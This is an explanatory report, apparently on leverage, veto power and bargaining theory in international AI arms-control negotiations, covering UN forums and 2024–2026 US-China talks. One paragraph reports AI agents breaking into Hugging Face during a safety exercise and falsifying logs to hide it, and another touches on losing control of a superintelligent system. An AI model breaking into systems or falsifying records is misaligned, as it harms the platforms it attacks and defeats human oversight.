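# Leverage and Veto Power Among States in International AI Arms-Control Negotiations

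## What states are negotiating, where, and by what voting rules

In arms control, states agree, often with potential enemies, to limit the weapons they build, hold, deploy or use. The limits proposed for artificial intelligence (AI) range from a ban on certain weapons that pick their own targets to caps on training the most capable general-purpose systems. Governments discuss these limits in several forums with different members and voting rules, so a state that can block a text in one forum may be outvoted in another.

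The classic account of arms control is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls its definition the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin held that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the cost and risk of the arms competition, and containing a war if one comes. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article published the same year, Schelling added that such cooperation need not lower the level of armament at all. Under this broad definition, a crisis hotline counts as arms control. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, reserve "arms control" for agreed limits and reductions, and call steps that reduce risk through transparency and cooperation "confidence-building measures".

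No outside authority enforces these limits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes arms control as a special case of regulation in which states regulate themselves and rely mostly on reciprocity. If one state cheats, the others must respond themselves, with sanctions, weapons of their own or military action. The paper also notes that limits can apply to access to the underlying technology or to the development, production or use of a weapon. This choice matters a good deal for AI because a rule about use concerns armed forces, while a rule about access or development reaches private companies. Fujimoto and Benz point out that these companies drive AI development in a way that they never drove nuclear weapons development.

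### Four things states discuss limiting

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, with no operator approving the strike. States dispute the exact definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, characterises such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition, because dropping "identify" might extend it to guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the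 United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the definition too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", but most states feared that it would exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the states' interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

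Autonomous weapons are the only one of the four subjects with an active intergovernmental process that has a mandate to write an instrument. The process runs under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026, the parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

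Nuclear command and control is the chain of sensors, communications, people and procedures a government uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Governments could use AI at many points in that chain. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed services. Under the strategy, AI helps interpret incoming information, and the priorities include integrating nuclear command, control and communications. The best-known proposed limit concerns only the final decision. Bruun and colleagues report that in June 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. Such an agreement would still allow AI to sort the warning data on which those humans rely. The General Assembly has voted on the subject and leaders have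 discussed it, but no body has a mandate to negotiate a treaty on it.

Military AI in general covers all other military uses of the technology. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, single out targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, where software advises a human who then decides. States are still exchanging views on this broader category. When Guterres asked for opinions on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, 31 member states answered, compared with 73 in the equivalent exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. In December 2025 the General Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Agreement is difficult partly because the category is so broad. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who compared past successes and failures of arms control, consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think limits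 on specific uses may be possible.

Limits on developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would differ from limits on weapons because they would apply before anyone had built a weapon. One proposal would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a system, and another would forbid training beyond some level of capability until safeguards exist. No intergovernmental body is negotiating such limits, though the risks behind them come up in talks between the United States and China. The UN has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI. But Fujimoto and Benz expect partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to bring frontier models into military tools, so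 the same model could come up in both military and civilian talks.

### Formal veto, de facto veto and leverage

A formal veto is a right, under a body's rules or a treaty's text, to stop a decision alone. Every party to the CCW has one because the parties decide by consensus, meaning a decision passes only if no participating state objects. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 conference, and that the final text uses "elaborate" instead. Its publisher favours a treaty, but the consensus rule is not in doubt. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) also reports that any single nation can block a proposal at the CCW.

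A de facto veto is the ability to defeat an agreement's purpose by staying outside it or breaking it, regardless of the voting rules. Suppose forty states agreed to cap the training of frontier AI and China declined to sign. The treaty could enter into force among the forty and still fail if Chinese developers built the system the cap was meant to prevent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the conditions that would keep an outsider from spoiling such an agreement: the outsider is sufficiently cautious, too far behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked from harmful development. A state that meets none of these conditions has a de facto veto.

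How much a state's absence weakens an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. A ban on autonomous weapons would change what its members use even if Russia stayed out. It is less certain that they would keep to the ban while facing a Russian army equipped with such weapons. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that European states had recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats.

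Leverage is a state's ability to change the terms others accept by offering, withholding or threatening something. Advanced AI chips are the obvious example. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of such chips to China. The restriction gives Washington something to trade, but it becomes leverage over an AI agreement only when Washington makes tightening or easing it depend on the agreement's terms. In Rediff's account, Bessent did not make that link.

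A state can have one of these forms of power without the others. Nauru, a Pacific island state without armed forces, is a party to the CCW and can object to a text there just as Russia can, though doing so would displease the other parties. But it has no chips to withhold, and no limit on AI would fail because Nauru stayed out. The United States and Russia cannot block a text in the General Assembly, but their refusal to join a treaty could deprive it of much of its effect. In December 2025 they and four other states voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which could give it leverage, but it has no vote in any UN body.

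### The forums and their rules

The table shows where states discuss each of the four subjects. "Binding" means binding under international law, though a non-binding text may still carry political weight.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal force of the output | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | A protocol binds the states that accept it; expert reports do not bind | Autonomous weapons |
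| General Assembly, First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | None of its own; it passes draft resolutions to the full Assembly | Autonomous weapons; nuclear command and control; military AI in general |
| General Assembly, full session | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommendations; the Assembly can also adopt a treaty text, which binds the states that ratify it | The same three, and civilian AI, including frontier systems, through a separate track |
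| Security Council | 15, including the permanent five | Nine votes in favour and, on matters of substance, no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States | Its decisions can bind all UN members | Debates on AI and security, without decisions so far |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states | Consensus | It drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them | No AI treaty under negotiation |
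| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | States that the hosts invite | Each state chooses whether to endorse the text | Not binding | Military AI in general |
| US-China dialogue | 2 | Both must agree | Political understandings | Military AI in general; risks from frontier AI |

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and its consensus rule would give any state several chances to block a sixth on autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026 the expert group worked under a mandate, recorded in CCW (2025), to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The elements in the report are not binding. A Review Conference of all the parties can open negotiations on a binding protocol,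 but only by consensus, and adopting the finished text also requires consensus. Each state then decides separately whether to accept the protocol.

Under majority voting, no single state can block a resolution, but the resolution has much less legal force. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Japan-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia voting against and the United States and France abstaining. *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that this was the 33rd year in a row of such resolutions. None of them obliged a nuclear power to disarm. The General Assembly's resolutions on AI have the same limit, but the votes show how few governments are opposed. Its December 2025 resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

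The Security Council can bind states that did not vote for a measure, which neither the Assembly nor the CCW can do. It is also the only UN body that gives five named states a veto the others lack. Its members have exchanged views on AI at formal meetings that the United Kingdom convened in 2023, the United States in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, produced the Chemical Weapons Convention and much of the text of the nuclear test-ban treaty in the 1990s. Because it requires consensus, it now goes for long stretches without agreeing even on what to negotiate, and sponsors of AI limits have turned to other forums.

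At REAIM summits, which are held outside the UN, no state can block the others from adopting a text, and none has to sign it. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 countries adopted a "Blueprint for Action" with 20 voluntary actions at the 2024 summit in Seoul. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Blueprint therefore mainly reflects agreement among states that were already willing.

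The US-China dialogue has the fewest members and covers much of what the UN's military forums leave out. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes a September 2026 agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, followed by plans to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Under Fujimoto and Benz's distinction, these are confidence-building measures because neither side has accepted a limit on what it may build.

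States that are blocked in one forum can also try another. Bruun and colleagues note that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as the states behind the 1997 landmine convention and the 2008 cluster munitions convention did. An objection in Geneva may therefore stop a CCW protocol but only delay a treaty elsewhere, while a state with no vote on that treaty may still be able to make it pointless. For each of the four subjects, the question is therefore which states can stop an agreement, which can only delay it, and which ones the others can pay or press to join.

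## How outside options and required consent shape a bargain

A state will sign an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well under it as without it. Economists and political scientists have used this condition to work out who gets the better terms and when no agreement is possible. The two factors that matter most in their models are each state's outside option, meaning what it expects to get if there is no agreement, and how many states must consent.

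### Dividing the gains between two states

The standard solution comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and each knows exactly what the other wants. Nash measured each person's gain from the point of no cooperation, which he set at zero, and listed conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. The two should not settle for one outcome if another would leave both better off. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Losing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Nash proved that the only outcome that meets these conditions is the one with the highest product of the two gains.

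When the two can pay each other in money, or in something that works like money, this means that each makes the same profit. A party's share is its outside option plus half the surplus:

share = own outside option + ½ × (value of the agreement − sum of both outside options)

The figures in this example are invented. An agreement between the leading state in AI and its closest rival is worth 100 in total, including benefits such as money saved and accidents avoided. Without an agreement, the leader expects 50 and the rival 20. The bargaining range, the set of agreements that both prefer to their outside options, therefore covers every split that gives the leader between 50 and 80. The leader's share x must maximise (x − 50) × (80 − x), which peaks at the midpoint of that range. The leader gets 65 and the rival 35, so each is 15 better off than without a deal.

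| Situation (invented figures) | Leader's outside option | Rival's outside option | Surplus | Leader's share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| The lead widens | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| The leader expects to win alone | 85 | 20 | −5 | No agreement | No agreement |
| A shared danger lowers the leader's option | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |

A wider lead gives the leader better terms but leaves less to gain from agreeing. If the leader expects to get 85 without a deal and the other state expects 20, their outside options add up to 105, and no division of 100 can satisfy both. The leader's expectation can prevent a deal even if it is mistaken.

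In the last row, the leader fears that an unrestrained race could end in a disaster it cannot control. The surplus grows from 30 to 50, which makes an agreement easier to find, but the leader's share falls from 65 to 55. A leading state therefore has a reason to play down the danger in negotiations, even if its own officials are worried.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived an alternative to Nash's solution from another reasonable set of four axioms. The two solutions give the same split when the parties can divide a fixed total as they like, as in this example.

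A more serious limitation is Nash's assumption that neither party can affect the other without its consent, because states can plainly harm each other. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases where threats matter. Suppose the leader can cut off the rival's supply of chips, which would lower the rival's outside option from 20 to 10 and cost the leader 4 in lost sales. If the rival believes the threat, the shares move from 65 and 35 to 68 and 32. If the cut-off would instead cost the leader 10, the shares stay at 65 and 35. In this model, a threat improves a state's terms only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the state making it.

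Power thus affects the terms even when everyone gains from an agreement. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argues this about the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite imaging. The states he studied disagreed mainly over which of several mutually beneficial arrangements to adopt, and their interests and relative power explained the results. They agreed on common rules for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution alone, but not for radio broadcasting or satellite imaging, where power was unequal and they disagreed on basic principles. Frontier AI looks more like satellite imaging, since a leading state can go ahead without anyone's permission. It would look more like the radio spectrum if each state's systems endangered other states so much that even the leader needed the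 others to show restraint.

### What a required consent is worth

Voting rules can give bargaining power to a state that has no technology to offer. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, introduced the term "veto player" for any individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. His examples are presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties. He built the theory for domestic politics and later applied it to the European Union. Applying it to treaties stretches it somewhat, but it suits a body like the CCW, where any party can block a decision by objecting.

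In a three-state version of the example, the third state expects 5 if there is no agreement, perhaps from selling drones that the agreement would ban, and it brings nothing that would raise the total above 100. If the other two can go ahead without it, they still get 65 and 35, and the third state keeps its 5. If the rules require its consent, all three must agree on how to divide the 100. Nash's 1950 paper covers only two parties, but the rule extends naturally to three if they maximise the product of all three gains. The surplus is then 100 − 50 − 20 − 5 = 25, and each state gets a third of it on top of its outside option, so the shares are about 58.3, 28.3 and 13.3. The formal veto raises the third state's share by about 8.3 and lowers each of the others' by about 6.7.

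Each additional state of this kind reduces the surplus by 5. With six of them nothing is left to share, and a seventh makes agreement impossible. Tsebelis (2002) generalizes this result in *Veto Players*. He calls the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo its "winset", which corresponds to the bargaining range here. The winset shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their positions, and more united internally. The number of parties to the CCW, 128, is therefore by itself a poor guide to the bargaining range there. A few parties that expect to lose heavily from limits on autonomous weapons can close the range by themselves, while a party that benefits from the limits may ask for concessions but does not close it.

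The value of a veto also depends on whether the other states can take the agreement elsewhere. Suppose the two larger states could conclude it in another forum without the third, but doing so would reduce the agreement's value from 100 to 90. They would get 60 and 30 there, which become their outside options in the original forum. The surplus from including the third state is then only 5, so that state's share falls from 13.3 to 6.7 and its veto is worth 1.7. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore gain from having a credible alternative to the CCW, even if they never use it.

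Tsebelis also stresses the power of the "agenda setter", the veto player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the leader could do this in the three-state example, it would offer the others barely more than 20 and 5 and keep almost 75. An agenda setter gains less when the winset is small, and nothing when it is empty.

The comparison between legislation and arms control is limited because the situation without an AI agreement keeps changing while states negotiate. When a parliament rejects a bill, the old law normally stays in force, but if states reject a limit on AI, their companies and armed forces continue to develop the technology.

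### Reaching a deal and making it last

Nash's rule describes what the parties will agree to, but not whether they will keep the agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both problems together. In the model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, and each can hold out, hoping the other will concede. Once they agree, they enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each gains in the short run by cheating while the other complies. If either catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good.

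Suppose a state gets z per year from the deal and a larger amount, a, while it cheats undetected. If cooperation collapses, it suffers a cost of c per year. The other side needs a time Δ to detect the cheating and respond, and r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. The state will comply if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

A state is more likely to comply when others would detect cheating sooner, when the deal's collapse would hurt it more, and when it cares about the distant future (a low r). A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has a smaller z and more reason to cheat.

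Fearon's main finding is that a long future also makes a deal harder to reach. If an agreement will last for decades, better terms bring decades of benefits, and a patient state loses little by waiting for them. In one of his examples, both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one. In the least efficient equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives about 18 per cent, and the average wait rises from one year to five. This could help explain why governments argue so long over the definition of an autonomous weapon, since a protocol's wording may bind them indefinitely.

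The result is clear only when there are two possible deals. If negotiators can split the difference, they usually agree immediately in models where each side knows the other's preferences. Fearon acknowledges that models with hidden preferences may or may not produce the result.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In a June 1955 memo, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He concluded that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to bear the cost of the arms race because Washington expected that Moscow would have to back down first. Monitoring also mattered, because the Soviet government suspected that on-site inspectors would spy and refused to admit them. Serious bargaining began in the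 1960s, over limits that each side could check from a distance.

Whether agreeing on terms or enforcing them is the greater problem seems to vary by subject. Drezner (2000) studied economic sanctions that several countries impose together and concluded that they fail mainly through poor enforcement, as private firms evade them and governments backslide. An AI agreement that relied on joint export controls could fail in the same way. Fearon cautions that serious negotiations are a biased sample, because states rarely begin them unless they think a deal could be enforced. The lack of negotiations on training limits for frontier AI may therefore reflect doubts about enforcement, and it does not show that governments could never agree on terms.

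### Promises when power is shifting

An agreement can also fail because it would change the balance of power. Fearon describes this as a commitment problem. A state may refuse a deal that benefits it today if the deal would strengthen its rival, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength later.

Extending the invented figures over six years shows how this works. The leader and its rival are deciding whether to pause AI development at the start of that period. If they pause, the rival catches up within a year, and the two then split the annual 100 equally. If they race for a year, the lead widens, and the leader can obtain 80 of the 100 in each of the next five years. Racing gives the leader 50 in the first year and 5 × 80 = 400 after that, for a total of 450. Pausing gives it 5 × 50 = 250 plus its share for the first year. Even if the rival handed over the entire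 100 that year, the leader would get only 350, so it races.

Both would do better with a binding promise. If the leader took its usual 65 in the first year and 78 in each later year, it would get 455 over the six years and the rival would get 145, compared with the rival's 120 if they race. But once the rival had caught up, it could insist on 50 a year, and nobody could hold it to the promised 22. The faster the balance can shift, the more a state stands to lose by waiting for such a promise to be kept.

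Fearon doubts that this problem explains many failures in trade talks, where he finds little evidence that governments feared military threats or extortion. In talks on AI, fear of military disadvantage is much more plausible. Finke (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026) argues that signatories' incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leading state and the next, which he puts at about seven months. He assumes that signatories could not switch off one another's AI projects, so the main reason to comply would be the damage that a violation does to a state's reputation. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

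### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

How much enforcement an AI agreement needs depends on what a state would do if it were sure its rival was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would race anyway, because winning alone is its best outcome. In a trust dilemma, it would hold back too, and it races only because it fears its rival will.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. They adopt, without defending, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand what is at stake and act rationally to protect their survival. They argue that if both assumptions hold, racing is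 extremely dangerous. A rival that saw its nuclear deterrent about to become useless might attack the project before it was finished. The developer might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

The table gives one state's payoffs. The trust-dilemma figures come from the paper, but the two one-sided payoffs are swapped here because their printed order contradicts the paper's definition. The 12 is invented to show how one change produces a prisoner's dilemma.

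| This state's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race (trust dilemma) | 2 | 1 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 12 | 1 |

If the other state holds back with probability p, then in the trust dilemma holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better once p exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This low threshold is the basis for Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They think states would mainly need evidence that others are complying, such as satellite images of data centres, and that fear of renewed racing might be enough to deter violations. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

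In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of p. Evidence that the rival is complying does not help, because a state does best by cheating a rival that complies. As in Fearon's model, the parties would need quick detection followed by a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If a single successful violation could bring permanent dominance, the injured state might have no chance to respond. Enforcement would then have to stop a project before it was finished, so some proposals include military strikes on data centres.

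The argument therefore holds only if leaders on both sides consider winning the race worse than mutual restraint, which requires them to agree on the danger. If one government thinks it could control a superintelligence, its payoff from racing alone may be 12, in which case it will race whatever the other does. A more fearful government that knows this will also race, because its payoff would be 1 if it races and 0 if it doesn't.

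Even a shared fear may not be enough to produce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

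There is little evidence that leaders do agree. Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI treaty would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He supports this with a statement signed by leading figures in AI from the United States and China, but these figures do not decide national policy. He also argues that governments willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share this fear, but that argument does not cover governments unwilling to negotiate. The US-China agreement on a channel for AI incidents suggests some common concern, but it restrains neither side. The two countries' continued competition does not settle whether they agree, because states in a trust dilemma also race when they distrust each other.

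The argument also has a narrow scope. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about superintelligence because, with current methods, it would need very large data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. For autonomous weapons, a state that cheats does not obviously risk its own destruction, so the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model.

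### Where the model fails

Nash assumed that each party knows what the other wants, but governments hide their outside options and have reasons to exaggerate them. In the starting example, a leader that convinces its rival that it expects 60 without a deal, instead of 50, gets 70 instead of 65. If the leader claims 70 and the rival claims 35, the total is 105, more than the 100 available, so no agreement seems possible even though the true surplus is 30. States also have reasons to exaggerate in Fearon's version of the model with private information, and they hold out even though delay hurts them, because waiting shows that they can manage without a deal. The uncertainty is unusually great with AI because a government may not know how capable its rival's unreleased systems are or how dangerous its own will be.

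The model also treats each state as a single person, but a government needs support from ministries, legislators and interest groups, which Fearon points out makes new offers hard to put together. During the nuclear test ban talks, US senators demanded on-site inspections that the Soviet government would not accept, and in 1963 the two sides settled for a partial ban that required no inspections. Domestic limits can also speed up a deal. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority from Congress expired. But in the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let such a deadline pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on agricultural subsidies.

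Finally, some stakes are hard to divide. States can split a budget or a missile quota 65 to 35, but not a decisive military advantage. Nash allowed for such cases by letting the parties draw lots, but a state that lost the draw would have little reason to accept another's permanent dominance. Fearon sees a similar difficulty in civil wars, where promises to share power are hard to believe because the side that takes power can crush its opponents. Some people have proposed a single international project to build superintelligence, which would give several states a stake in the same system. Its members would still have to agree on who could order the system's use and who could stop it.

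## The United States and China

The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for training and running AI, and their companies build the most capable models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued large clusters of AI chips around the world. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the catalogued computing performance and China about 15 per cent. These shares are rough, because the catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and companies have built a great deal since. Chinese firms also rent chips in data centres abroad, and a count by territory assigns those chips to the host countries.

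An agreement among all the other states would therefore cover about a tenth of the compute in that catalogue. Adding only one of the two would not help much. A limit that excluded the United States would not bind the most advanced developers, and one that excluded China would give the United States a strong reason to withdraw before China caught up. Both countries thus have a de facto veto over limits on frontier AI. An American refusal would defeat a limit immediately, while a Chinese refusal would take about as long to do so as China needs to catch up.

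### How large the American lead is

On 26 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump said that the United States leads China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two years (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Finke's estimate is also about seven months. Trump's "at least a year" is within Epoch's range but well above its average, and the higher figures he mentioned are outside it.

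Part of the difference may arise because Epoch compares models that outsiders can test, whereas a president may have unreleased systems in mind. American companies do hold some models back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and it gave only selected defenders access to it.

The gap in chips is also easily confused with the gap in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China can be years behind in chips and only months behind in models, because its developers can buy or rent some American chips and learn from American models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous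 Mistake* that the Chinese company DeepSeek "almost certainly" trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western ones. If they are right, the gap in models partly measures how fast Chinese developers can copy what American companies release. It would grow if those companies stopped releasing their best systems, and an American pause would slow China down too.

Trump also had a bargaining reason to choose a high number, since he cited the lead to explain why he did not want to share technology. China's view of the gap may matter more in the talks than its true size. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to think it can catch up, according to VOA. If China expects to catch up soon, it has little reason to accept terms that reflect its present weakness.

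### From Lima to Washington

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The two leaders had not made such a statement together before. The statement covered only the final decision and included no means of checking compliance.

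Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of four meetings expected that year. The known results were mainly about trade. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) places their agreement on an AI alert system at the next summit, in September.

Shortly before the September summit, the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place in the United States during the eighth round of those consultations. Bessent leads for Washington on these matters, so the officials who discuss AI incidents also discuss tariffs. This makes it easier for either side to exchange a concession on one subject for one on another, but a quarrel over trade could also interrupt the AI talks.

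The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November. The White House also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would trigger the channel or what a notification would contain. In the Chinese account, as reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

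Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in either country. This has happened within the United States, where nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the channel to cover cases of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

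A government that reports an incident also reveals something about what its systems can do. The leading state has more to reveal, so it has a reason to set the reporting threshold high. McGuire thought the limited September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account of the meeting,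 both sides also promised more cooperation on AI.

Bessent made the more specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remarks are consistent with Bessent's account, but they concern AI in general and do not confirm a specific military commitment.

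Bessent's wording leaves the scope uncertain. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of launching a "major military operation". A rule on any decision could cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule on major operations probably would not. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since a commander who approves a machine's plan after ten seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, welcomed the understanding but warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Lima statement covers far fewer decisions, but both governments published its wording, so each can hold the other to it.

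Trump's position on broader rules was unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders at APEC, where Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report of the same day in which Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. He may have meant rules that each country would write for itself, though this is a guess.

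It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate round in November. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He and the US trade representative also met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng before APEC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the American officials complained afterwards about farm purchases and rare earths, but it does not describe a session on AI, and neither do the reports in VOA and Mint. The two presidents did discuss AI, but there is no public sign that the exchange of testing practices has begun.

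Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin that day, for about 70 minutes. The four points of their joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, refined petroleum supplies, the reach of the International Criminal Court, and nuclear risk. The declaration does not mention AI or repeat the Lima commitment on nuclear decisions. AI is also missing from the topics listed in The New Indian Express' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, though the leaders may have raised it in private. The declaration does promise a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. AI in nuclear command would fit into that dialogue, and Russia would then be part of the discussion.

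### Who gains from equal limits

An equal limit can take several forms, and the leader loses much more under some than others. In this invented example, the leader starts at 100 and its rival at 93, and each gains one unit a month if unrestrained. The table shows their positions a year later.

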